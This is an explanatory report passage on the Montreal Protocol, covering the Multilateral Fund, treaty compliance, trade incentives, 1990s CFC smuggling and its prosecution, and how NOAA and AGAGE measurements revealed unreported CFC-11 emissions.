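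At their 1990 meeting in London, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. They gave it $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover the accession of India and China, both of which joined.

The Fund pays what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a refrigerator factory needs a new production line. A line that uses CFCs would cost $1 million and one that doesn't would cost $1.4 million, and the substitutes would add $100,000 to running costs during the changeover. The Fund would pay the extra $500,000, and the factory's owner would still pay the $1 million that the CFC line would have cost.

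Rich countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its members' dues. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries decides which projects to pay for. If the committee has to vote, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. The World Bank and three United Nations agencies help countries prepare and carry out the projects.

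In 1997, three of these agencies reported figures that work out to between $5 and $8 per kilogram of yearly use their projects would eliminate. The World Bank, for example, had $250 million of projects to phase out just over 50,000 tonnes. By November 2023, countries had contributed $5 billion to the Fund, or about $150 million a year.

The Fund now pays for replacing HCFCs and cutting HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on US$695 million for 2027–2029. Of this, $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier years. The budget for the previous three years was nearly $1 billion.

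Payments also caused problems. Spending was slow at first, and by June 1997 the UN Development Programme had spent $62 million of the $158 million in its portfolio. Each proposal to tighten the treaty became a negotiation about money as well. According to the OECD study, the prospect of compensation encouraged some rapid expansion of capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals, because a country with more factories could claim more for closing them.

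Developing countries could join without cutting their CFC use straight away. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95% in China and nearly tripled in India. This was legal, since developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC use until 1999. For the first few years, the two largest developing countries mainly gave the Fund's donors a promise to stop later.

### When a member breaks the rules

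Article 4 was aimed at countries outside the treaty. Governments chose a much gentler approach for members that missed their targets. Patrick Szell, who helped design the non-compliance procedure, explained why in a passage quoted in the OECD study. The drafters feared that a government facing something like a trial would become defensive and the ozone layer would suffer as a result. They also thought that countries often failed for technical, administrative or economic reasons, which punishment would not fix.

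The Implementation Committee can only make recommendations to the annual meeting of all the members. The meeting can arrange help, issue a caution or, in a serious case, suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, as it did with North Korea in 2025.

The early cases suited this approach. In the mid-1990s Russia, Latvia and Lithuania said they could not meet the deadlines for developed countries. They did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the other members recommended help from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund. By 1997 it had approved nearly $120 million for projects in 11 countries that were meant to eliminate up to 45,000 tonnes of use a year.

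Russia was the most serious case because it still had large CFC factories. From July 1996 it limited its exports of these chemicals to developing countries and members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. In 1997 governments made part of this restriction a general rule. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4A*, a country that still makes a chemical for its own market after its deadline may not export used or recycled supplies of it, except for destruction. This makes it harder to pass off new gas as recycled. At the same meeting, governments agreed to require import and export licences but rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to introduce them.

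These incentives did more to make countries join the treaty than to make them obey it. Ratification is public, so members can easily make trade and payments depend on it. But a member with a secret CFC factory keeps its access to trade, and perhaps to the Fund, until someone discovers the factory. Barrett warns that climate treaties have the same weakness if they penalize only countries that stay out, because a government can join and then ignore its obligations.

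### Threats, payments or cheap substitutes?

The trade restrictions were hardly ever used, which is an obvious objection to Barrett's argument. He even writes that they "have not been imposed", which is not strictly right, since the bans on trading the chemicals took effect in the early 1990s. But the bans had little left to restrict. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, were outside the treaty, and none was a significant producer or user.

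Barrett replies that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. In 2003 the European Union was preparing tariffs on American goods because the United States had kept illegal tariffs on steel. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But a treaty's trade threat would also go unused if every country had wanted to join anyway. Better evidence that the threat worked would come from a country that could have managed outside the treaty but joined because of its exports.

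South Korea comes close. Its own production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. The estimated cost of changing over was much higher than the money it could expect from the Fund. But South Korea had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty's trade provisions put its access to the American and European markets at risk. It joined in 1992. (Later it agreed not to draw on the Fund at all.)

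South Korea exported electronics, so the biggest trade threat it faced was a possible ban on products made with CFCs. This threat probably did more than any other restriction to persuade it to join. Governments gave up on the ban a year after South Korea joined, and nobody could have enforced it, but Korean officials could not have known that for certain in 1992. They also had other reasons to join, including access to new technology and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs, so the evidence that the threat persuaded them is strong but not conclusive.

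The timing of other countries' decisions seems to suggest that payments mattered more than trade measures, but the dates alone can't separate the two effects. The 1987 text already contained trade restrictions, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before the London meeting in 1990. Many joined soon after governments agreed to create the Fund. But in 1990 governments also began to close the gap that had let developed countries keep selling CFCs to countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out less attractive.

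*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) used ratification dates to estimate how governments' decisions to ratify affected one another. Its model allows for membership becoming more attractive over time, as it would if substitutes were getting cheaper. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the results as evidence that the trade restrictions led countries to join because others had. The threshold argument predicts this, but the result depends on the model separating the influence of other members from everything else that was changing. Duncan Brack's 1996 study of the treaty's trade provisions also concluded that they had helped significantly to attract members.

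More recent evidence suggests that trade terms can affect countries that are already members. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* reports that signing a new regional trade agreement led countries to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their Montreal targets, but that agreements with clauses on these chemicals offset the increase.

The rival explanation is that the problem was unusually easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, following Sunstein, points to reasonable substitutes and to benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Markets also put pressure on producers without help from the treaty. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, before the treaty's import ban on refrigerators containing CFCs had begun, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology increased their exports. Partly because of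 this experience, China brought its deadline forward by five years, to 2005.

Cheap substitutes probably mattered most, because both the trade threats and the payments depended on them. If conversion had cost ten times as much, the treaty would have needed far more members before its trade restrictions persuaded anyone, and the Fund would have needed tens of billions of dollars. Payments were probably decisive for China and India, which could have made their own CFCs, and trade threats were probably decisive for exporters such as South Korea. The United States and the European Community needed less persuading because they had their own reasons to cut CFCs, but they wanted some assurance that the industry would not move abroad. The OECD study found very few documented cases of such moves.

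## Why did CFC smuggling flourish in the 1990s, and why did it fade?

Trade restrictions and payments gave governments reasons to join the treaty, but smugglers could still profit from price differences between countries. In January 1997, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* reported that smugglers bought CFC-12 abroad for as little as $2 a pound and sold it in the United States for up to ten times as much. The American price stayed high because the tax on CFC-12 was rising, legal production had ended, and tens of millions of cars still needed the gas.

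### A tax, a ban and 80 million cars

The United States began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1990. The tax was higher for chemicals that could destroy more ozone, and it applied in full to CFC-11 and CFC-12.

| Year | Tax on a pound of CFC-12 |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.37 |
| 1993 | $3.35 |
| 1994 | $4.35 |
| 1995 | $5.35 |
| 1996 | $5.80 |
| 1997 | $6.25 |

The rates for 1993 to 1995 come from *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, an article by Boroshok, a government economist. The last two rates follow from *26 USC 4681*, which adds 45 cents for each year after 1995. Legal sales and use of the taxed chemicals fell from 375 million pounds in 1993 to 135 million in 1995, but production limits were tightening at the same time, and Boroshok points out that these would have raised prices even without the tax. A smuggler could charge close to the taxed price and keep the money that would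 have gone to tax. On 1 January 1996 the United States also banned imports and new production for its own market.

One case shows what a single load could earn. Two men from Brownsville, Texas, admitted helping to bring 1,200 cylinders of CFC-12 from Russia in 1995, roughly what fits in one shipping container. They had understood that the gas would go on to Mexico, but trucks took it to Long Island, New York. EPA put its street value at about $720,000, or $20 for each of the 36,000 pounds. That looks like a price from after the ban, because in late 1995 a legal 30-pound cylinder still cost only about $250. The margin on the same load at each price, before freight and middlemen, is:

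| | At the late-1995 price | At $20 a pound |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $300,000 | $720,000 |
| Purchase at $2 a pound | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Gross margin | $228,000 | $648,000 |
| Tax on a legal load that size | $192,600 (1995 rate) | $208,800 (1996 rate) |

At the 1995 price, unpaid tax makes up 84% of the smuggler's margin. At a price of $20, it makes up less than a third, and scarcity accounts for most of the rest. So the tax probably did most to start the black market, and the ban then made smuggling much more profitable. However, smugglers often sold below the legal price, which peaked at $20 only briefly.

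Demand for CFC-12 came from old cars. About 80 million American vehicles built before 1994 had air conditioners designed for it. Boroshok puts the number nearer 90 million and reports that owners had converted only 5,000 of them by the end of 1995. Converting one cost up to $300. If a leaking system needed two pounds of gas (an invented figure), a refill would have cost $56 to $80 at the legal retail price of $28 to $40 a pound, so an owner had little reason to convert an ageing car.

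American companies had plenty of legal CFCs in stock, between 90 and 150 million pounds by Boroshok's account. But they had committed 90% of that stock to large customers with long-term contracts. Small garages had to compete for the rest, which made them likely to buy cheap cylinders with doubtful paperwork.

### How the gas got in

Most of the early contraband came from Russia, according to EIA's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). Russian factories had far more capacity than their home market needed. The World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004) reports that Russia produced 74,513 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1992 and consumed 48,929, both weighted by how much ozone each substance destroys. Brokers in Europe bought the surplus and sent it to the United States. By January 1997, American officials were also naming India and China as main sources,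 the Associated Press reported.

Much of the trade passed through ordinary ports with false paperwork. Some importers declared new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty let countries trade recycled CFCs outside its limits. This became easier in 1994, when EPA lifted its import quota on used CFCs. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia. EIA considers that quantity unfeasible, since Russia still made new CFCs and had no incentives for recovering old ones.

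Smugglers also brought CFCs into the United States as transit cargo, which owed no tax because it was bound for another country. CFCs were still legal in Latin America and the Caribbean, so dealers declared a destination there and then sold the gas in Florida. In 1995, a Florida court convicted a shipping manager, Irma Henneberg, on 34 counts of falsifying cargo documents to make it appear that CFCs had left the country. Other smugglers labelled cylinders as propane. Some exported cylinders full of sand so that they could reuse the same import papers, according to ACHR News, a trade magazine for the air-conditioning industry.

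Some people also smuggled CFCs on a small scale. A one-pound can that cost $1.50 in Mexico sold for as much as $18 in the United States, according to EPA's *Texas Man Sentenced for Smuggling CFCs* (1997). The man had tried to carry 60 pounds of CFCs on a Greyhound bus.

### Operation Cool Breeze

American companies that sold CFCs legally, or had invested in substitutes, wanted the smugglers caught. In 1994 DuPont noticed that some CFCs were selling at prices too low to cover the cost of making them and the tax. That October EPA, the Customs Service and the tax authorities announced a joint investigation with help from the industry's lobby group. An EPA official told buyers to be suspicious of any refrigerant priced below the tax, which was then $4.35 a pound.

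Customs called its Miami task force Operation Cool Breeze. In January 1995 a grand jury there indicted two people for smuggling 100 tons of CFC-12. The Justice Department's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* called it the first known use of the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, against such imports. (The release bears the date 1994, apparently a typing error.)

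Larger cases followed in Miami and elsewhere. Most of the outcomes below come from EPA's *1998-1997 Enforcement Actions Under Title VI of the Clean Air Act*, and Jose Diaz's comes from EPA's *Enforcement Wrap-Up* (1996).

| Defendant | Offence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration U.S.A., a Florida company | Diverting 4,000 tons of CFCs to the American market | $37.4 million fine |
| Roland Wood, its president | The same scheme | 37 months in prison, a $375,000 fine and forfeiture of over $13 million in assets |
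| Johnny and Mark Simpson, brothers | Conspiring to import 4,000 cylinders from Mexico | 46 months in prison each |
| Jose Diaz | A scheme behind more than 123 diversions of CFC-12 | 39 months in prison and a $10,000 fine |
| William Morris | Illegal imports from Canada and Mexico | 36 months in prison and $16.7 million in restitution |
| Joseph Kodel | Distributing 1.3 million pounds and evading over $6 million in tax | 12 months of home confinement and a $6.3 million penalty |

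Criminal sentences were only loosely related to the quantity of gas involved. The Simpson brothers' 4,000 cylinders held about 120,000 pounds, while Wood's company diverted some 8 million pounds. Wood pleaded guilty, whereas a jury convicted the Simpsons. EIA reports a five-year sentence for the manager of a shipping firm that filed false manifests.

By early 1999 Operation Cool Breeze had seized more than 1 million pounds of CFCs, won 17 convictions and recovered $5.4 million from overseas accounts, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*. EIA gives national totals of 119 convictions or guilty pleas, $40 million in fines and 76 years of prison time, an average of under eight months per defendant. It dates these totals from 1998 to mid-2003, but the fines are hard to explain unless they include the $37.4 million from August 1997.

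Cases involving gas labelled as recycled remained difficult to prosecute. In January 1997, prosecutors charged Dennis O'Meara, who ran a recycling company in California, with illegally importing 28 one-ton containers of used refrigerant. O'Meara blamed the case on a paperwork dispute with EPA and Customs. The conviction EPA announced that November was for a different offence, which was easier to prove with a laboratory test. O'Meara had sold Los Angeles's water and power department 2,600 pounds of recycled gas that was not pure enough.

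### How much did smugglers bring in?

American estimates for the mid-1990s differ widely.

| Period | Million pounds | Tonnes | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | 15 to 30 in total | 6,800 to 13,600 | Supply-and-demand report for EPA |
| 1995 | 40 a year | 18,100 a year | Joint estimate by industry and government |
| 1996 | at least 20 | 9,100 | Federal officials in January 1997 |
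| 1996–97 | 7.5 to 15 in total | 3,400 to 6,800 | Supply-and-demand report for EPA |

These figures cannot all be right, because the officials' figure for 1996 alone is higher than the EPA report's maximum for 1996 and 1997 together. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Associated Press explains how the officials arrived at their figure, and the basis of the 40 million is equally unclear.

More is known about the EPA report, which *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney, 1999) summarised. EPA's consultants estimated yearly demand from the number of machines still running on CFC-12 and the gas each would need to replace leaks and losses during servicing. They then compared this demand with stocks and recycled gas. In principle, smuggled gas should appear as demand beyond the legal supply. But according to a study for Environment Canada (1998), the 1997 edition acknowledged illegal imports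 and then left them out of its calculations. That edition estimated stocks at 31 to 69 million pounds. The 38-million-pound range is larger than the amount of smuggled gas the method would have had to detect, so the smuggling figures probably rest partly on the judgement of people in the trade.

EIA gives the 1994–95 range as 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes, but it appears to have mistaken American tons for metric tonnes. Fifteen to 30 million pounds is 7,500 to 15,000 American tons of 2,000 pounds.

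The lower estimates seem more believable. Total American demand for CFC-12 was 27 million pounds in 1998 and presumably higher in 1996. But if smugglers had added 20 million pounds to the legal stockpile in 1996, it would be hard to explain why prices briefly rose from $9.50 to $20 a pound that year.

Customs caught very little of the gas, whichever figure is right. By January 1997 officials had confiscated 1.5 million pounds, or 7.5% of their estimate for 1996. That share is too high, because the seizures went back to 1994 but the estimate covered only 1996. If 15 to 30 million pounds also came in during 1994 and 1995, the share falls to between 3% and 4%. Using the lowest figures from the EPA report, it is about 8%.

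Investigators traced 8 million pounds of gas to Refrigeration U.S.A., more than five times all the gas confiscated by January 1997, though customers had bought most of it before the authorities arrived. If one company could handle that much, a few large dealers may have handled much of the trade, and convicting them could have reduced smuggling significantly.

Air measurements could not have settled the argument over how much CFC was smuggled, because much of it came from factories that were allowed to make it. Smuggling did harm by sustaining production at those factories and by giving drivers a reason not to switch to other refrigerants.

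### "Second only to cocaine"

In October 1994 George White, a Customs agent in Miami, said that the *amount* of CFC smuggling there was second only to drugs. Accounts of this trade often repeat a stronger version, that CFCs were second only to cocaine among the goods smuggled through Miami. EIA's *Miami vice* changes "drugs" to "cocaine", and the group's 2023 briefing says a Florida state attorney compared the *value* of the contraband. The Christian Science Monitor went further in 1999, writing that CFC-12 could earn a smuggler a better profit than cocaine.

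White's version is plausible. CFCs may even have ranked first by weight, since one company alone diverted 4,000 tons. The claim about value is much harder to support. At late-1995 prices, the EPA report's range for 1994–95 is worth roughly $60 million to $125 million a year nationwide, and none of these accounts gives a figure for any other contraband. A tenfold markup on a $2 pound of gas would make a profit of $18, while a pound of cocaine sold for thousands. The saying is best taken as a local agent's impression, given while the government was publicising a new crackdown.

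### Europe's slower response

Europe had a price gap too, with CFC-12 that cost about $2 a kilogram in China selling in the European Union for $35 as "recycled" gas. Industry analysts put the European black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, which would have made it at least as large as the American one. Yet the EU disbanded its study group on illegal trade in 1996 for lack of evidence. Duncan Brack, the British researcher who had studied the treaty's trade rules, warned that smuggling would get worse until officials made a major arrest.

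The breakthrough came in 1997 from a Belgian company that had bought gas from Taifun, a German firm that claimed to be selling recycled material from German military stocks. The cylinders had Chinese markings. Tests found no impurities, so the gas could not have been recycled. The buyer told the authorities, who intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons over three years. If it sold all the CFCs at $35 a kilogram, its gross margin on them was about $21 million. In 2001 its director received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, a much weaker deterrent than the American penalties.

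European factories also supplied the black market. According to EIA's *Unfinished Business*, they were still allowed to make CFCs for developing countries, and one large Dutch plant made about 80% of its sales to local brokers, after which the gas was hard to trace.

### Why did the trade decline?

Prosecutions best fit the timing of the American decline. The EPA report estimated that illegal imports halved in 1996–97 and attributed the drop to law enforcement. By then large dealers were facing prison, and EPA required importers of used CFCs to apply for permission and document where the gas came from. Cases also seem to have become smaller. EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling* (2000) describes about ninety cylinders hidden on a boat, far less than the container loads of 1995.

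However, some of the smuggling that seemed to stop may only have moved. Seizures in Miami had become rare by February 1997, but customs officials told Chatterjee (1997), in *Customs Agents Crack Down On Freon Vendors*, that smugglers might have changed routes. Others were already reporting a shift to the Mexican border. One Miami agent later boasted of having taught smugglers "to try it someplace else".

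The scrapping of old cars reduced demand more slowly but permanently. Car makers had stopped using CFC-12 in new models by 1994, so each old car scrapped meant one fewer possible customer. This explains why the American market didn't recover later, but it can't explain a halving in two years, when most of the 80 million vehicles were still on the road. The EU reduced demand faster by banning most sale and use of CFCs, which left little legal trade among which smugglers could hide their goods.

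The Russian closures came too late to have caused the early American decline. At first the World Bank's project paid Russian companies to stop using CFCs but did nothing about the factories that made them. The Bank then found that companies were reluctant to convert while cheap CFCs were on sale. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reports that ten countries promised $19 million to shut the plants, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility.

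Seven producers stopped making CFCs and halons at the end of 2000 and had permanently closed their production capacity by mid-2001. They received $17.3 million after the closures were confirmed, and the Bank was to monitor the sites for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. The effort cost about $26 million in total, or 90 cents per kilogram of the final year's output. Multilateral Fund projects to convert users had cost $5 to $8 per kilogram of yearly use.

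Russian output had doubled from 14,196 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, and the plants had capacity for 140,000. Without the closures, smugglers could have kept buying from Russia for years. But they already had another supplier in China, where CFC production had grown from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996. China replaced Russia as the main source of contraband.

Governments adopted the licensing rule in September 1997, at the meeting where EIA presented an undercover investigation. EIA had posed as a buyer for the European market and asked Chinese companies for CFCs, and one company had offered fake recycling certificates. The licences covered new, used and recycled gas, which gave officials a way to refuse suspicious shipments. The United States, for example, stopped licensing "recycled" CFCs from South Africa after a broker told EIA's investigators that dealers there were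 passing new gas briefly through mining equipment and selling it as used.

Licences do little to stop smugglers who mislabel their goods. When EIA returned to China in 2005, a trader who had used up their export licence offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a, the legal substitute. Licensing probably made smuggling harder but didn't stop determined smugglers. China closed its main CFC plants by 2007 with money from the Multilateral Fund, removing a supply that licences had failed to contain.

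Meanwhile smuggling had spread to developing countries, whose limits on CFCs began in 1999. India taxed CFC imports at 54% and neighbouring Nepal at 5%, so traders sent CFCs through India to Nepal under customs seal and carried them back across the border, often on handcarts. EIA estimates that 880 tonnes entered India this way between early 1999 and mid-2000. Nepal declared imports of 420 tonnes in that period but used only about 50 tonnes a year. The excess is good evidence of smuggling, but it is less than half of EIA's estimate.

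Smuggling into the United States therefore fell early on mainly because of prosecutions, and the market stayed small afterwards mainly because demand shrank. But as long as factories somewhere could make CFCs cheaply, smugglers tended to respond to enforcement in one country by moving the gas to another.

### The same trade in newer gases

When rich countries began restricting HCFCs, smugglers turned to HCFC-22, and Miami was again a centre of the trade. The Kroy Corporation illegally imported 418 tonnes of it, worth almost $4 million. It used false declarations and diverted transit cargo, much as CFC dealers had. Investigators spotted suspicious shipments early by comparing customs declarations with the import allowances EPA had issued. A court sentenced Kroy's director to 30 months in prison.

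Prosecutors also pursued the buyers. A senior vice-president of Marcone, an appliance-parts company, pleaded guilty in a case involving about 55 tonnes of black-market HCFC-22, according to ICE's *Miami man pleads guilty in illegal refrigerant smuggling operation*. Marcone had to pay more than $1 million in fines and other penalties.

HFCs were smuggled next. The EU began cutting their supply in 2015, and by 2018 prices had reached six to thirteen times their earlier level. In November 2026 Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases* described a thriving illegal trade into the EU and Britain, with Chinese gas arriving through the Balkans and sellers advertising on Alibaba and Facebook Marketplace. HCFC-22 still has a black market. For *Cold play*, Ngwenya (2026) bought a cylinder of it for cash from an unregistered dealer in the South African port of Durban.

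## How did air measurements reveal new CFC-11 emissions?

Smugglers in the 1990s could buy CFCs from legal factories, but legal production of CFC-11 for ordinary uses had ended by 2010. Emissions should then have fallen each year as the bank of CFC-11 in existing products emptied. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, May 2018) reported that yearly emissions had instead risen by about 13 Gg, or a quarter, after 2012. It concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it.

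The concentration of CFC-11 in the air kept falling during this time, but about half as fast as before. The case for illegal production depended on explaining why the decline had slowed.

### Two monitoring networks

James Lovelock, a British scientist, first measured CFC-11 in the air in the summers of 1970 and 1971, at Adrigole in Ireland. NOAA began collecting weekly samples at five sites in 1977. A second five-site network started a year later and grew into the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), which universities and research institutes in several countries run together. The AGAGE details below come mainly from Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, which the Protocol's members commissioned.

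| | NOAA | AGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 12 remote sites | Nine stations and three affiliated ones |
| Sampling | Pairs of flasks about once a week, plus automatic instruments at six of the sites | Automatic instruments at every station, taking 12 to 34 measurements a day |
| Detectors | Electron capture and mass spectrometry | Mass spectrometry, with identical instruments at the nine main stations |

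NOAA's sites range from Alert in the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole. Twelve sites are enough to calculate a global average because CFC-11 mixes so thoroughly that its concentration differs by only about 1% from pole to pole. Staff fill flasks with air when the wind isn't carrying pollution from nearby towns, then send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado.

There, a gas chromatograph pushes the air through a long, narrow tube. Gases travel through it at different speeds, so they come out one after another. One instrument measures CFC-11 by how strongly it captures electrons. Another breaks the molecules into charged fragments and counts those of a particular mass. After NOAA upgraded the second instrument in 2009, measurements from the two flasks in a pair typically agreed to within 0.25 parts per trillion (ppt), or about 0.1% of the CFC-11 present.

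Slow drift is a worse problem than random error, because an instrument that reads slightly higher each year will produce a false trend. NOAA guards against drift by repeatedly measuring air stored in high-pressure cylinders. Between 2010 and 2017, its mass spectrometry results stayed consistent to better than 0.1 ppt, and its electron capture results to about 0.2 ppt. It calibrates the two methods separately, so a mistake in one calibration should not affect the other.

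The networks also check their results against each other. From 2008 to 2012, NOAA's electron capture readings fell about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's. That gap, equivalent to nearly 5 Gg of emissions a year, became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration in 2016. Both networks publish their data. AGAGE's data now cover many gases besides CFCs, and *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases* (Western, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) uses them to estimate yearly emissions of 42 compounds.

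Scientists could also rule out volcanoes or any other significant natural source. The oldest air trapped in packed polar snow dates from before industry made CFC-11, and it contains no detectable amount of the gas. Practically all the CFC-11 that the networks measure was therefore made in factories.

### From concentrations to emissions

A bathtub with the drain open is a fair picture of CFC-11 in the atmosphere. If the level falls more slowly than the drain should allow, water must be coming in. In symbols, with *G* for the amount in the air, *E* for yearly emissions and *τ* for the atmospheric lifetime:

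change in *G* per year = *E* − *G*/*τ*

The networks measure *G* and how fast it changes, and other research supplies the lifetime. Rearranging gives the emissions:

*E* = *G*/*τ* + change in *G* per year

Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that 100 Gg of CFC-11 adds 4.3 ppt to the global average, so 1 ppt corresponds to about 23 Gg. For the lifetime, Montzka and colleagues mostly used 57.5 years. This is longer than the best estimate of 52 years, but it matched one of the detailed atmospheric models with which they later checked their results. With these round numbers, the sum goes as follows:

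| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 247 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Loss per year (concentration ÷ 57.5) | 4.3 ppt | 4.0 ppt |
| Observed fall per year | 2.1 ppt | 1.0 ppt |
| Emissions needed to make up the difference | 2.2 ppt | 3.0 ppt |
| The same in gigagrams (× 23) | about 50 Gg | about 70 Gg |

By 2016 there was less CFC-11 in the air, so sunlight destroyed about 0.3 ppt less of it each year. This explains a small part of the slowdown, but not the remaining 0.8 ppt per year.

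The published emission estimates are 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year for 2014–2016. These ranges, like the others below, are one standard deviation either way. The second estimate covers slightly earlier years than the table, when the concentration was falling faster. The conference abstract *On the unsteady decline of atmospheric CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2017) gave an average fall of 1.3 ppt a year for 2013–2015, which implies emissions of about 63 Gg a year. The published 67 Gg lies between that and the 70 Gg in the table.

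An error in the lifetime affects the estimate of total emissions much more than the estimate of how much they rose. Using the 52-year lifetime would raise both totals in the table by about 10 Gg but change the difference between them by less than 1 Gg. Montzka and colleagues found that any lifetime from 43 to 67 years would change their figure for the rise by about 1.5 Gg.

The researchers' own calculation divided the atmosphere into three connected boxes instead of one: the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and the stratosphere. Air took about 1.1 years to mix between the hemispheres. A model with twelve boxes gave much the same emissions.

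### What changed after 2012

Forecasters had expected CFC-11 to fall 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002, as production ended and the bank ran down. Instead, the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 ppt a year for a decade, and then the decline slowed. NOAA's fact sheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) gives the expected fall for 2015–2017 as 2.5 ppt a year and the observed fall as 1.1 ppt a year. All three of NOAA's measurement systems (two for flask samples and one using automatic instruments on site) detected the slowdown.

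Set beside the production that governments reported, the emissions that Montzka and colleagues derived look like this:

| Year | Emissions (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 69.5 ± 2.6 | 54.1 |
| 2002 | 54.4 ± 2.1 | 31.8 |
| 2006 | 50.8 ± 2.4 | 10.9 |
| 2010 | 51.1 ± 4.7 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 50.9 ± 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 ± 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 ± 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 64.8 ± 2.2 | no figure yet |
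| 2016 | 68.0 ± 6.4 | no figure yet |

Emissions in 2014 were about the same as in 1999, when factories were openly making more than 50 Gg a year. It is also odd that emissions held steady between 2002 and 2012, since reported production fell by more than 30 Gg. The bank may have been leaking more than forecasters assumed, or some unreported production may have begun earlier. The air data don't show which, and the 2018 paper bases its argument on the rise in emissions after 2012.

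The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres widened at the same time. About 90% or more of emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the gas takes about a year to spread south, so the north always has slightly more. The gap should shrink as emissions fall, but after 2012 it grew by half. Chipperfield and colleagues found a somewhat larger increase, from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017.

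The widening gap between the hemispheres is good evidence that northern emissions rose, but a poor guide to how much. Between 1978 and 2016, each additional 10 Gg of yearly emissions was associated with a gap about 0.36 ppt larger. At that rate, a rise of 13 Gg would have widened the gap by about half a ppt, but it widened by about twice that. The gap is sensitive to details that nobody knows well, such as how far north the gas escapes and how quickly air crosses the equator.

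A clue to the location of the emissions came from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii with a NOAA observatory at about 3,400 metres. In autumn, polluted air from Asia sometimes reaches it, carrying higher concentrations of the refrigerant HCFC-22, the solvent dichloromethane and carbon monoxide. Concentrations of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to rise with them in the same samples only after 2012.

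Montzka and colleagues then used a computer model and weather records to trace where the air had been in the previous 30 days. In both 2011 and 2016, the air in samples with high HCFC-22 had passed over eastern Asia, but these samples contained extra CFC-11 only in 2016. The wind brought Asian pollution to Hawaii in both years, so a change in the wind alone can't account for the difference. Japan was an unlikely source, since air from there was found in samples with both low and high CFC-11.

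The group also roughly estimated the amount by multiplying China's HCFC-22 emissions (about 150 Gg in 2015) by the ratio of extra CFC-11 to extra HCFC-22 in the Hawaiian samples. This gave 30 to 40 Gg of CFC-11 a year for 2014–2017, which was 10 to 35 Gg more than an earlier estimate for China in 2008–2009. The same method gave 440 Gg for dichloromethane in 2016, close to a separate estimate that China used 455 Gg in 2015 in ways that let it escape into the air. Even so, the group wrote that they could not reliably identify the origin from their data. Later measurements closer to the source showed that much of the increase came from eastern China.

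### Could it have been the weather?

The most serious alternative explanation to new emissions was a change in atmospheric circulation. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so air that sinks from there contains less of it and dilutes the air below. If less of this air sank for a few years, the concentration at the surface would fall more slowly even if emissions had not increased.

A change in circulation should also affect other long-lived gases, so Montzka and colleagues looked at CFC-12, CFC-113 and nitrous oxide. Several gases did behave unusually in 2015, which suggests that circulation played some part that year. But the change in CFC-11 was much larger and continued through 2016, when the changes in the other gases had stopped or begun to reverse.

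Slower mixing of air across the equator could not by itself explain the wider gap in CFC-11 between the hemispheres. Without more CFC-11 entering the northern air, the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 to 1.7 years. That would also have made two other gases, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, accumulate in the north, but measurements of them showed that the mixing time had changed by less than 10%.

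The remaining possible explanation was a change in the exchange of air with the stratosphere. In *The continued slowdown in the decline of atmospheric CFC-11*, slides for a 2017 conference, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues calculated that this exchange would have had to weaken by about 20% worldwide to explain the measurements, with almost all of the change in the Northern Hemisphere.

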